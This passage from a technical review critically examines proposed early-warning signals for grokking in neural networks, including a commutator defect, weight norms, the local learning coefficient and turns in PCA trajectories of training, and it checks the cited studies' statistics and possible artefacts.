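Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, first applied this rule to modular arithmetic. The networks were trained on six operations on numbers modulo 97, with three seeds for each. Four operations grokked (addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b²) and two never did (a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab). Xu dates grokking here to the step when a run reaches 90 per cent accuracy, which most of the grokking runs did between steps 1,900 and 3,400. The alarm came before grokking in all 12 of the runs that grokked, by 600 to 1,600 steps (mean 1,117).

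Xu reports a sign test in which the probability that all 12 alarms would come before grokking by chance is about 0.0002. This rules out a signal that is equally likely to come before or after grokking, but not one that fires early in every run for some unrelated reason, which would also come first 12 times out of 12.

The later preprint covers an encoder-decoder transformer trained on 2,048 SCAN commands and a smaller transformer trained on only 50 Dyck bracket sequences. It dates grokking to the point where accuracy is at least 98 per cent in three consecutive evaluations. On SCAN, the signal preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. On Dyck, the results table lists a lead for all 15 grokking runs, although the text gives the number as 14. The length of the lead varied widely between runs.

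| Run | Alarm | Grokking | Lead | Lead fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, learning rate 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 | 112,000 | 97.4 per cent |
| SCAN, learning rate 0.001 (seed 2024) | none | 2,500 | none | none |
| Dyck, learning rate 0.003 (seed 2024) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 16.7 per cent |

Detection was less reliable when Xu varied the learning rate on modular arithmetic. The same four operations grokked at all six learning rates, but only 43 of the 72 runs (60 per cent), which included three seeds per setting, had a detectable alarm and entered the analysis of lead times. The runs without an alarm were probably mostly the fast ones, because at the highest learning rates the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, close to the rule's floor of 20. Xu describes its rise in those runs as concurrent with grokking.

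Xu also tested a much slower setting, in which grokking addition took about 570,000 steps. The alarm came before grokking in both runs, but the size of the lead is unclear because the preprint's figures are inconsistent. It gives a typical lead of 558,000 steps and a lead fraction of 0.55, but 558,000 is 98 per cent of 570,000. The run it illustrates has a lead of about 400,000 steps out of 585,000, or 68 per cent.

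Another change in the weights may come before the defect rises. In one addition run, the two largest singular values of the query matrix became nearly equal at step 1,700. These values measure how strongly this attention matrix stretches its inputs along its two main directions. The defect alarm followed at step 2,000, one singular value became dominant at step 2,800, and accuracy reached 90 per cent at step 3,100. Xu suggests that near-equality makes the network's internal directions unstable, so the order of the batches matters more. The same sequence did not occur on SCAN and Dyck, where the largest singular values were nearly equal from the start and one became dominant only after grokking.

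### How the dates affect the Dyck leads

The Dyck leads depend on the accuracy rule used to date grokking. In a separate analysis of three runs at a learning rate of 0.001, Xu dated grokking by the first time accuracy reached 95 per cent. The alarms stayed at step 200, but the leads became much shorter.

| Seed | Lead to 98 per cent, held for three evaluations | Lead to first 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
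| 42 | 2,700 | 400 |
| 137 | 4,200 | 1,200 |
| 2024 | 7,300 | 800 |

The order of the runs changes too. Seed 2024 was the slowest to hold 98 per cent but reached 95 per cent before seed 137. The corresponding leads on SCAN shrank from 5,300–6,200 steps to 1,500–2,300. The alarm still came first in all six runs under the changed rule.

The alarms at step 200 also relied on a baseline that included the supposed rise in the defect. The first three measurements set the baseline, and because measurements in these runs were at least 100 steps apart, step 200 was among them. The alarm also came at the same step in all three runs, so it could not have been used to predict which would grok first.

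At a learning rate of 0.01, Dyck training was unstable. Accuracy crossed 98 per cent between 80 and 87 times in each run, as the network repeatedly reached the general solution and lost it. Xu suggests that the small training set may contribute by creating shallow basins that large steps can enter and leave. The run mentioned earlier first passed 98 per cent at step 900 but stayed above it only from step 11,900. The alarm also fired at step 900. The results table gives this run a lead of 11,000 steps, measured to step 11,900, but the lead to the first crossing is zero.

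### A power law between a quantity and part of itself

Xu's most striking claim is that the warning improves as training slows. On SCAN, the fitted relation between the lead and the grokking step is

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

An exponent above 1 means the lead grows faster than the grokking time. The fit explains 99 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the lead. The exponent is 1.13 for Dyck and 1.27 for modular arithmetic, and Xu takes this agreement as evidence of a universal property of grokking.

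But the lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so the formula relates the lead to a number used to calculate it. Suppose the alarm fired at step 800 in every run, regardless of what happened in training. A run that grokked at step 1,700 would have a lead of 900, and one that grokked at step 115,000 would have a lead of 114,200. If lead is plotted against grokking step with both axes logarithmic, the line between these two points has a slope of 1.15.

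The same thing happens with the full data. Replacing the alarm steps of all 11 SCAN runs with 800, while leaving the grokking steps unchanged, gives a fitted exponent of 1.15, and the fit explains 99 per cent of the variance. An alarm that carries no information about the run therefore reproduces the law almost exactly. Any fixed alarm step gives an exponent above 1, because subtracting the same number of steps removes a larger share of a short run than of a long one.

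The Dyck exponent of 1.13 is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be 1, and Xu reports that an earlier fit with only three learning rates gave 0.91.

The formula cannot hold for long runs, since a lead can't exceed the time to grokking. For SCAN, the predicted lead exceeds that time whenever grokking takes more than about 39,000 steps. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, the predicted lead is about 140,000 steps.

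Someone monitoring a run would know the alarm step and want to predict the grokking step, so they would need to use the SCAN formula in reverse. For an alarm at step 1,500, the formula gives two possible grokking steps, roughly 4,700 and 29,000. The two runs with an alarm at that step grokked at 4,000 and 16,000. For an alarm at step 3,000, as in the slowest run, the formula has no solution.

A more useful test is whether later alarms go with later grokking. Across the 11 SCAN runs they do to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.69. However, the alarm steps vary only about fourfold, from 700 to 3,000, while the grokking steps vary 68-fold. The learning rate also affects both, and whoever trains the network already knows the learning rate. Among the Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, the relationship is reversed:

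| Seed | Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 2024 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 42 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

Three runs are too few to establish that early alarms go with late grokking, but they offer no support for the opposite.

### Curvature divided by the size of the gradient

Xu interprets a rising defect as rising curvature. For small test steps, the defect is approximately

|H_B g_A − H_A g_B| ÷ (|g_A| × |g_B|)

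where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the loss on the two batches. Each term above the line contains one Hessian and one gradient, while the denominator contains two gradients. If the gradients on both batches halve and the curvature stays the same, the defect doubles.

A network with one weight shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the loss on each batch is a bowl with the same curvature, with its lowest point at w = 0.001 for batch A and w = −0.001 for batch B. The curvature then cancels out of the formula, which leaves

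defect = 0.002 ÷ (|w − 0.001| × |w + 0.001|)

At w = 0.1, the defect is 0.2. At w = 0.01, it is 20.2, which is 101 times as high and just above the floor of 20. The alarm would fire simply because training had approached the bottom of a bowl whose shape never changed.

Gradients on the training data usually shrink as a network finishes memorising, so the alarm could be a response to the end of memorisation. That would explain why it comes before grokking and why the defect also rises in runs that never generalise. This explanation may be wrong, because with cross-entropy the curvature shrinks too. For a single choice between two answers, where p is the probability the network gives the correct one, the size of the loss's slope with respect to the logit is 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p), so their ratio approaches 1 as p approaches 1. But a batch gradient averages the gradients of many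 examples, which can cancel, so it can become small while the curvature remains.

Shrinking weights could also raise the defect. If a network normalises a layer's output, halving that layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature, so the defect doubles. Xu's arithmetic transformers contain normalisation steps, and the grokking runs used strong weight decay, which shrinks weights. Plotting the gradient lengths, the weight norm and the numerator of the defect formula alongside the defect would show which of them had changed.

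### Runs that never grok

The two arithmetic operations that the networks never grokked provide a direct check for false alarms. Accuracy on held-out data never exceeded 78 per cent in any condition, yet the defect grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, passing the tenfold threshold. Whether it also passed the floor of 20 depends on the baseline. The run with the largest rise among these controls, 47-fold, would have needed a baseline of at least 0.43.

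Xu does not list alarm steps for the control runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. But Xu calls the onset of the defect "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking, which implies that the alarm also fires in runs that never grok.

The total size of the rise separates the two groups much better. The defect grew at least 513-fold in the grokking runs, compared with at most 47-fold in the controls. A threshold of 100 times the baseline would have flagged all 12 grokking runs and none of the controls. But it would have been crossed later, and the preprint does not give the lead time at that threshold. Xu notes that the curves of the two groups overlap early on and that the separation is visible only in retrospect.

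Xu reports that the defect accelerates to a comparable degree in runs without weight decay. Of 12 such runs, only one eventually generalised, at step 41,700.

In the later preprint, Xu reports "no false positives" on SCAN and Dyck, but this means only that none of the six control networks, trained without weight decay, grokked. It doesn't show how many of them set off the alarm. Xu also trained one SCAN network and one Dyck network that failed to grok despite the usual weight decay. These would be especially good tests because they differ from successful runs only in their seed, but Xu leaves them out of the tables of alarm steps.

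The two preprints draw different conclusions from similar evidence. The arithmetic study says that the defect can show that the landscape is reorganising but cannot predict whether a network will grok. The SCAN and Dyck study calls the defect a robust early-warning signal and recommends monitoring it during training. The controls support the arithmetic study's more cautious conclusion.

### What happens when the gradient is altered

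Xu also intervened in training to test whether the geometry causes grokking. In the arithmetic experiments, Xu first trained a network normally and found the main directions in which its attention weights had moved. Xu then trained the network again and, from step 500, split each gradient into a part along 16 of these directions and a remainder, and reduced the remainder by a chosen fraction.

Reducing the remainder by 75 per cent delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps. Removing it completely prevented grokking in all 12 runs. As a control, Xu repeated the procedure with 16 random directions. Partial reduction shifted grokking by fewer than 50 steps. Complete removal again prevented grokking, because 16 directions are far too few for a network with 290,000 weights.

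Xu concludes that grokking requires movement along the learned directions. But the intervention keeps that movement and removes movement in all other directions, so it shows that the other directions are necessary. The random control is also less informative than it seems, because almost none of the gradient lies along 16 random directions. Partly reducing the rest therefore shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so it would largely undo this change.

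To test the opposite effect, Xu pushed the weights along the commutator direction every 50 steps, with pushes 50 to 500 times as long as an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs grokked at about the usual time, around step 3,200. Pushes in random directions made no difference either.

The results on the other tasks were mixed.

| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large push along the commutator direction | No effect (repeated pushes) | No grokking within the run | About 50 per cent faster |
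| Repeated noise | No effect | Somewhat faster | About 40 per cent faster |
| Removing gradient outside the learned directions | No grokking | Slower | About 50 per cent slower |
| Penalising that part of the gradient | No grokking | No grokking within the run | Slower |

The speed-up on SCAN is smaller than reported. Xu reports that noise made the network grok at about step 8,500, 32 per cent sooner than the fastest unmodified run. That run grokked at step 9,500, so the improvement was about 11 per cent. A 32 per cent improvement would fit a baseline of 12,500 steps. The unmodified runs in this experiment took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps to grok, so an improvement of 1,000 steps could easily be due to chance. In the main SCAN experiment, networks with the same learning rate grokked by step 7,200 without intervention.

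The Dyck effects are larger. The single push reduced the time to grokking from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, and suppression increased it to 4,500. Xu restarted the altered runs from the same initial weights as the unmodified ones, which makes the comparison fairer. But the unmodified runs in the main experiment took from 2,900 to 7,500 steps depending on the seed, so the result needs repeating over many seeds.

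The suppression experiments show that blocking much of a network's movement slows or prevents learning. They don't show that the defect is the cause, because removing part of the gradient changes almost everything about training. The boosting experiments come closer to testing the defect itself, and boosting had no effect in modular arithmetic, where the timing evidence is most extensive.

Neither kind of experiment measures how well the alarm predicts grokking. A signal can predict an event without causing it, and a necessary condition can appear long before the event or in runs where the event never happens. For example, even if grokking always required a rise in the defect, an alarm based on that rise could fire at step 200 in every run.

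## Weight norms

The weight norm requires the least computation of the four signals, because it needs only one pass over the weights and no data. In Golwala's timings, it took 0.34 milliseconds, about a tenth as long as a training step. Anyone training a network could record it continuously, so even a short advance warning would be useful if it were reliable.

### Why researchers expected the norm to fall first

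While a network is still learning its training data, the loss gradient mostly determines how the weights change. Once the network fits the data, its weights can move in some directions without changing its outputs on the training examples. The gradient has no component along these directions, so weight decay can move the weights along them towards a smaller norm. If the generalising solution has a smaller norm than the memorising one, this drift can lead the network to generalise.

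Liu and colleagues based their account of grokking on this drift. Varma and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), proposed that two circuits compete inside the network and fit the training data equally well. The general circuit takes longer to learn but needs smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) turns this into a formula for the delay between memorisation and generalisation:

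delay ∝ ln(squared norm after memorising ÷ squared norm after generalising) ÷ (learning rate × weight decay)

For plain gradient descent, doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay. The paper reports a good fit over 293 runs, but *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) found a weaker effect across 384 settings. Doubling the decay there cut the time to generalisation by about 36 per cent, though that time includes memorisation, so the two results are not exactly comparable. The formula is also hard to use for forecasting, because it requires the norm of the general solution, which a researcher learns only after a similar network has grokked.

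Nanda and colleagues also write that stronger weight decay speeds up grokking, but the epoch counts in their appendix show the opposite, with grokking taking about 3,000 epochs at a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0. The two counts are probably swapped, since Kataria's sweep and an experiment by Golwala both support the claim that stronger decay speeds up grokking. In Golwala's experiment, cutting the decay from 1 to 0.1 partway through training delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to about step 16,300 on average.

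### Golwala's comparison over eight seeds

Golwala compared the weight norm with two other warning signals on the same runs. The main experiment used a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the multiplication table modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Golwala took measurements every 100 steps and dated grokking to the first evaluation with held-out accuracy above 95 per cent.

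Each alarm compares a quantity with its value at step 3,000, the baseline, using a threshold that Golwala fixed beforehand on a separate seed. The norm alarm fires when the sum of the norms of all the weight arrays drops below 75 per cent of its baseline, and the ILDR alarm fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its baseline. A third alarm fires when a running average of the gradient falls below half its baseline.

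Golwala groups held-out examples by their correct answer and finds the centre of each group in the layer before the output. The ILDR is the mean squared distance between centres divided by the mean squared distance of examples from their own centre. Halving every representation would divide both averages by four and leave the ratio unchanged, so shrinking all the representations equally can't trigger a warning.

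The ILDR threshold is low in absolute terms. Golwala used up to 1,500 examples, or about 15 per answer. With groups this small, the centres differ by chance even if the representations contain no information about the answer, which gives an ILDR of about 0.14. With that baseline, the threshold would be about 0.35, a level at which the groups still overlap heavily.

| Seed | Grokking | ILDR alarm | ILDR lead | Norm alarm | Norm lead | Gradient lead |
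|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,300 | 4,800 | 500 | 5,500 | −200 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 5,400 | 4,400 | 1,000 | 5,700 | −300 | 2,300 |
| 2 | 5,900 | 4,600 | 1,300 | 6,800 | −900 | −6,500 |
| 3 | 4,700 | 3,900 | 800 | 5,200 | −500 | −5,800 |
| 42 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,300 | −300 | 1,900 |
| 123 | 5,200 | 4,100 | 1,100 | 5,600 | −400 | −300 |
| 777 | 5,100 | 3,900 | 1,200 | 5,600 | −500 | −4,400 |
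| 9999 | 4,200 | 3,500 | 700 | 4,700 | −500 | −4,300 |

The norm alarm lagged in all eight runs, by a mean of 450 steps (standard deviation 200), while the ILDR alarm led in all eight, by a mean of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). The gradient alarm was erratic. In three runs it fired at step 3,100, the first evaluation after the baseline, and in four others it fired more than 4,000 steps late.

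The runs grokked in nearly the same order as their norm dates and their ILDR dates, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.89 respectively. The ILDR date therefore helps predict when a run will grok, although the earlier caution about dating grokking at 95 per cent accuracy still applies. The norm date is about as closely correlated with grokking but comes too late to use.

The ILDR requires held-out examples with known answers, so a researcher can use it only for an ability already under test. Each measurement also takes 136 milliseconds, so measuring every 100 steps adds about 41 per cent to the training time.

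Golwala then varied the operation, the modulus, the number of layers and the share of data used for training. The norm alarm lagged in every arithmetic condition, by 500 to 2,300 steps. Each condition was run only once, though, and a difference of 1,000 steps between two conditions means little, because seed 42 grokked at step 5,000, 5,900 and 6,400 in three experiments that appear to use the same settings. The ILDR leads for moduli 43, 67, 97 and 113 were 1,800, 2,600, 500 and 800 steps, which do not fit Golwala's claim that the lead grows with the modulus.

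### A lead of 12,600 steps on permutations

The result reversed when Golwala trained a larger network, with two layers and twice the width, to combine permutations of five objects. In this single run, the norm alarm fired at step 7,600 and the network grokked at step 20,200, a lead of 12,600 steps or 62 per cent. The ILDR alarm fired at step 5,400. (Golwala's discussion places the norm change at around step 12,500, about 7,000 steps after the ILDR alarm, but that figure is close to the norm's lead, not its date. The two alarms were 2,200 steps apart.)

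The same rule can fire late on one task and early on another because the weight norm may fall in two stages. Suppose the norm is 100 at step 3,000, drifts down to 85 during the plateau, and then drops to 60 as the network generalises. An alarm set at 75 fires only during the final drop, so it comes late. If the norm instead drifts down to 70 during the plateau, the alarm fires before the drop, possibly thousands of steps early. The order of events is the same in both runs, which differ only in the size of the early drift.

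The baseline, step 3,000, also matters. It was on average 59 per cent of the way to grokking in the eight multiplication runs but only 15 per cent of the way in the permutation run, so the norm had far more time to fall by a quarter before grokking in the permutation run. But time alone can't explain the reversal. With only 20 per cent of the multiplication table used for training, grokking came at step 15,800, and the norm alarm still came 1,100 steps later. Something about the permutation task or the larger network must have let the weights shrink earlier, but one run isn't enough to tell which.

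At Golwala's settings, weight decay alone would cut the norm by a quarter in 288 steps. In the eight multiplication runs, the alarm came 1,700 to 3,800 steps after the baseline, so the gradient must have counteracted the decay for most of that time.

Golwala concludes from the eight seeds that the fall in the norm is "a downstream consequence of grokking, not a precursor". This does not hold in general, because the norm fell 12,600 steps before grokking in the permutation run. Even the multiplication runs show only that the norm had not fallen by 25 per cent before grokking. According to *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), the norm usually starts to fall before held-out accuracy rises quickly.

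The choice of baseline matters a lot in Kataria's data. In 14 runs with a clear delay between memorisation and generalisation, the norm fell steadily over that period. At generalisation, its median was 42 per cent of its value at memorisation, and in three quarters of the runs it was at or below about 54 per cent. A 75 per cent rule with its baseline at memorisation would therefore have fired before generalisation in most of these runs. Kataria used a different kind of network and selected only runs that grokked, so these results don't measure how reliable such an alarm would be.

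The weight norm at memorisation had almost no rank correlation (0.06) with when a network grokked, but Kataria reports that networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. The 14 runs had different learning rates and weight decays, which both affect how fast the norm falls, so this relationship may largely reflect those settings, which the researcher already knew.

### Grokking with a rising norm, and with a fixed one

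Networks can grok without a falling weight norm. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes a two-layer network that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while its norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same pattern, also on modular arithmetic. A detector based only on a falling norm would miss these transitions.

The norm can still affect when networks grok if weight decay is present. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first let small networks train freely on addition modulo 59. The norm rose during memorisation and then fell, and the networks grokked when it reached about 55. This value varied by only 1 to 2 per cent as the share of the addition table used for training increased from 30 to 65 per cent.

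They then tested whether grokking requires that value by holding the norm fixed, rescaling all the weights after every step. The networks grokked at every norm tested, but much later at higher ones.

| Norm held at | Share of the natural value | Median step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 85 per cent | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 100 per cent | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 115 per cent | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 130 per cent | 27,925 |

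Over most of this range, raising the held norm by a tenth of its natural value roughly doubled the time to grokking. A single rescaling had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back. So the network can generalise without reaching the natural value, but a high norm slows generalisation. This is further evidence against treating the norm as a mere consequence.

The effect depends on the architecture. With layer normalisation, which many transformers use, the size of many weights that come before it has no effect on the output. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalisation, Truong and colleagues found that holding the norm of any one group of weights high delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two. Without normalisation, the strong effect returned. The total norm is therefore a poor signal of a change in behaviour in a normalised network, because much of it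 can change without affecting the output.

Even without normalisation, an alarm set at the natural value would need calibration. That value rose from 49 to 63 as weight decay fell from 3 to 0.3, and from 42 to 67 as the modulus rose from 29 to 97. The value is less stable across network designs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a spread of 14.5 per cent among five networks of equal width. To calibrate the alarm, a researcher would need earlier runs of nearly the same network on nearly the same task, and those runs would already show roughly when to expect the transition.

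### Weights that do not affect the fit

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) use a more selective measure, q, which is the length of the part of the weight vector that decay can remove without disturbing the training outputs. At each checkpoint, they find the directions in which a tiny change to the weights leaves all the training outputs unchanged, then project the weight vector onto those directions to get this part.

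The two-weight network shows how q differs from the total norm. Its output depends only on the product ab, which stays unchanged along the direction (a, −b). At a = b = 1, the weight vector has no component in that direction, so q is 0 although the norm is 1.41. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the vector lies almost entirely along that direction, so q and the norm are both about 10.

Sager and colleagues measured q in networks learning addition modulo 31 under nine learning rules, with three seeds each. A learning rule here is how the network computes its learning signal and turns it into weight changes. Some rules add a push at right angles to the gradient, and two send errors backwards through fixed random weights. At epoch 300, all 27 networks had perfect training accuracy and zero held-out accuracy.

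| Learning rule | Mean q at epoch 300 | Held-out accuracy passes 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback controller | 11.7 | Epochs 450 to 750 |
| Standard backpropagation | 14.3 | Epochs 750 to 1,500 |
| Equal signal for every neuron | 14.5 | After epoch 1,500 |
| New random push at each step | 15.4 | After epoch 1,500 |
| Fixed push that fades as loss falls | 21.9 | Epochs 750 to 1,500 |
| Random feedback, direct to each layer | 27.8 | Not by epoch 15,000 |
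| Random feedback, layer by layer | 28.5 | Not by epoch 15,000 |
| Fixed push | 48.9 | Not by epoch 15,000 |
| Only the signs of the gradient | 49.1 | Not by epoch 15,000 |

At epoch 300, q was at most 22.02 in every run that later generalised and at least 27.71 in every run that did not, so it distinguished the two groups long before accuracy did. Their total norms overlapped at that epoch, with values as high as 42.2 in the first group and as low as 41.3 in the second.

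The value of q did not indicate when a network would generalise. The networks with the fading push had the highest q of any that generalised, yet they generalised sooner than two groups with much lower values.

The separation may also reflect the learning rule rather than the state of the individual network, because each rule either succeeded with all three seeds or failed with all three. Sager and colleagues checked this by varying one setting within a rule. Standard networks with a weak decay of 0.0001 had a q of 31.3 at epoch 300, above the lowest values in the failing group, yet all five grokked. When the researchers varied the strength of the fixed push, q was as high as 24.9 in successful runs and as low as 18.6 in unsuccessful ones. Among runs with identical settings, q differed by only about 0.1, and these differences did not consistently predict which seeds would succeed. No single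 threshold of q would therefore work across settings, even for predicting whether a run will generalise.

### What the LLC adds to the norm

In the informal grokking experiment described earlier, the LLC and the norm traced nearly the same curve, which raises the question of whether the LLC is worth the much greater computation it requires. Singular learning theory gives no general reason for the two to move together. In the free energy, the LLC multiplies ln n, so its contribution grows with the amount of data. The norm enters only through the constant term. If the learner initially considers small weights more probable, following a bell curve centred on zero, that term includes a penalty proportional to the squared norm, which stays the same however much data the learner sees.

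The curves may look alike because, on modular arithmetic with weight decay, the simpler solution also has smaller weights. Strong localisation in the estimator, discussed earlier, could make them look more alike.

The weight norm can rise while the estimated LLC falls, as happened during later stages of training in the in-context regression network of Hoogland and colleagues. Edmund Lau has reportedly trained networks that grokked with a very large norm but a small LLC. As a partial explanation, Louis Jaburi suggested that scaling up a network's first layer and scaling down its last by the same factor changes the norm but should leave the LLC constant. The solutions of the two-weight network described earlier behave in the same way.

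The LLC can therefore contain information that the norm lacks, but there is little evidence that it provides this information earlier in grokking. In another informal experiment, where networks learned the multiplication tables of finite groups, the LLC dropped sharply at the same time as held-out accuracy rose. The LLC also fell in some networks that never grokked the full table.

Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed and their networks still grokked, so estimating the LLC during those runs would be a direct test. If the LLC fell before held-out accuracy rose, shrinking weights could not explain the drop, and the LLC would have given a warning of grokking that the norm could not.

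## Turns in the trajectory of outputs and weights

Rescaling a network's layers can change its weight norm without changing its predictions. Such a change does not affect an output trajectory, because the trajectory consists only of the network's predictions.

This trajectory is still closely related to the loss landscape. If a network learns by minimising squared error, its loss is the squared distance between its outputs and the correct answers, so any change to the weights that lowers the loss also moves the outputs closer to those answers. Researchers can track the trajectory without knowing which ability will appear, as they can with the LLC and sharpness, and tracking it doesn't require gradients.

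However, some changes inside a network don't affect its outputs. An output trajectory would probably not have shown the first stage in the formation of the induction circuit described earlier, when its heads began to compose.

### From checkpoints to a turn

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of their paper on the LLC, sets out a detailed method for finding turns. The researchers apply principal component analysis to the outputs recorded at each checkpoint, as in the two-dimensional plots described earlier, but keep three components. A checkpoint's position along a component is its score, and the three scores from successive checkpoints trace the run as a curve in three dimensions. The researchers smooth this curve by averaging neighbouring checkpoints, then plot it in the plane of each pair of components.

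They look for two kinds of turn. At a cusp, the path slows to a stop and leaves in a new direction. At a vertex, it follows the arc of a circle unusually closely. To find a vertex, they draw the best-fitting circle at each point and look for places where many neighbouring points share nearly the same one. For example, the path with coordinates (t, 1 − t²) has a vertex at t = 0, where the circle's centre is (0, 1/2). The squared distance from the path to this centre is

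t² + (1/2 − t²)² = 1/4 + t⁴

By t = 0.1 the path has moved about 0.1, but its squared distance from the centre has changed by only 0.0001.

Smoothing can produce a turn in a single plane, so Hoogland and colleagues count a turn only if all three planes show a cusp or vertex at the same step. The centres in the three planes must also match a single point in three dimensions. This point represents the outputs of a hypothetical network that the real one briefly circles. The researchers can inspect these outputs for clues about what the real network is learning.

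### Six turns in two runs

The method found two turns in a run of the language model and four in a run of the regression model.

| Run | Turn | LLC boundary it supports | Turn relative to boundary | State of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 6,500 | 500 after | Previous-token heads begin their main rise |
| Language | 17,700 | 17,000 | 700 after | Induction heads have formed |
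| Regression | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 after | In-context learning is emerging |
| Regression | 34,500 | 40,000 | 5,500 before | In-context learning has levelled off |
| Regression | 106,100 | 126,000 | 19,900 before | Predictions on large inputs are getting worse |
| Regression | 168,900 | None nearby | None | Normalisation weights are collapsing in earlier layers |

The turns do not consistently come before or after the LLC boundaries. Three of the eight boundaries (steps 900 and 8,500 in the language run and step 320,000 in the regression run) have no turn nearby.

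Only the turn at step 7,000 clearly precedes a known ability. It comes 1,500 steps before the stage in which induction heads form, a lead fraction of 18 per cent. Hoogland and colleagues identify it with the bend that Olsson and colleagues saw in larger models. But the largest output values at the centre of this turn mostly occur where the next token begins a new word, which has little to do with induction. The network seems to have been learning roughly when words end. The outputs at the centre of the turn at step 17,700 emphasise the repeated patterns that induction heads complete, but this turn came after the heads had formed.

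A monitor could not have identified the earlier turn at step 7,000 either, because the path circled its centre from about step 6,500 to step 10,000. An alarm that required the whole arc would have fired 1,500 steps after the induction stage began.

In the regression run, the turn at step 34,500 came about 11,500 steps after in-context learning levelled off, and the turn at step 106,100 came well after predictions on unusually large inputs began to get worse.

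Turns might still reveal changes that don't show up in the loss curve. Hoogland and colleagues describe a network that quickly learns a rule of thumb for some inputs while slowly learning everything else. Once further learning of the rule of thumb can no longer reduce the loss, the network's trajectory turns, but the loss keeps falling smoothly because the slow learning continues.

The researchers used turns to support boundaries already found with the LLC and did not propose them as an early warning. The later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, keeps those boundaries and the evidence on behaviour and structure, but drops the turns and divides training into stages using the LLC alone.

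### A random walk also turns

The main objection to treating turns as meaningful is that principal component analysis can produce them from pure noise. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes the method's effect on a random walk, a path in which every step points in a random direction.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. The shape that principal component analysis finds depends only on these distances, so almost every such walk produces the same picture. After t of n steps, the score on component k is

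score = A × cos(πkt ÷ n)

where A is a constant for each component. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and its scores matched the formula closely.

According to this formula, the first score falls steadily throughout the walk, while the second falls until halfway and then rises again. Plotted against each other, the two scores form a parabola with its vertex at the halfway point. A researcher who analysed 20,000 steps of a random walk would therefore find a turn at step 10,000. If the researcher dropped the last 8,000 steps and repeated the analysis, the turn would move to step 6,000, although nothing happened to the walk at either step.

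This artefact could easily be mistaken for an early warning. If researchers end each run at 1.2 times the step of its transition, the artificial turn comes at 0.6 times that step, a lead fraction of 40 per cent in every run. The turn would also come later in slower runs, so it would seem to predict when each transition happens.

Because the components are fitted to the whole run, later checkpoints affect where an earlier turn appears. If a monitor refitted the components at every new checkpoint, a random walk would always seem to have turned at half the current step. One way to check for this is to remove the last part of a run and repeat the analysis. A turn that reflects a real change in the network should stay near the same step, rather than move as an artificial one would.

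The share of variance that each component explains can also look meaningful when it isn't. A random walk's steps contain slow and fast oscillations in equal measure. The cosine for component k oscillates k times as fast as the first, so it must have 1/k the amplitude and 1/k² the variance. The terms 1/k² sum to π²/6, so component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the total variance.

| Component | Random walk | Language run | Regression run |
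|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 per cent | 56 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 2 | 15 per cent | 15 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 3 | 7 per cent | 7 per cent | 5 per cent |

In the language run, the first few components account for almost the same shares of variance as they would in a random walk. A high share in these components is therefore not evidence that the curve is meaningful, although the similarity doesn't mean that the model moved at random.

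Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also applied the method to the weights of three real networks, including a large image classifier trained on ImageNet. In all three, the trajectories resembled a random walk with drift, meaning random steps added to steady movement in one direction.

Hoogland and colleagues accept the objection and treat the cosine curves as the null hypothesis, but they say the scores in their runs look like cosines only during parts of training.

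Their requirement that all three planes turn together offers some further protection against passing by chance. An ideal random walk fails this test. Halfway through, its path has a vertex in the plane of components 1 and 2 and in the plane of components 2 and 3, but is momentarily straight in the plane of components 1 and 3. No other step can pass, because the path in the plane of components 1 and 2 is a parabola, which has only one vertex. Drift and uneven gaps between checkpoints could change this result for a real run, so finding out how often the test passes by chance would require simulating walks with the same drift and checkpoints as the run.

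Too few checkpoints can also make a gradual turn look abrupt. Olsson and colleagues saw a sharp point in the paths of their models, but Hoogland and colleagues, who used more checkpoints, found a smooth curve in the same place.

### Turns towards a known solution

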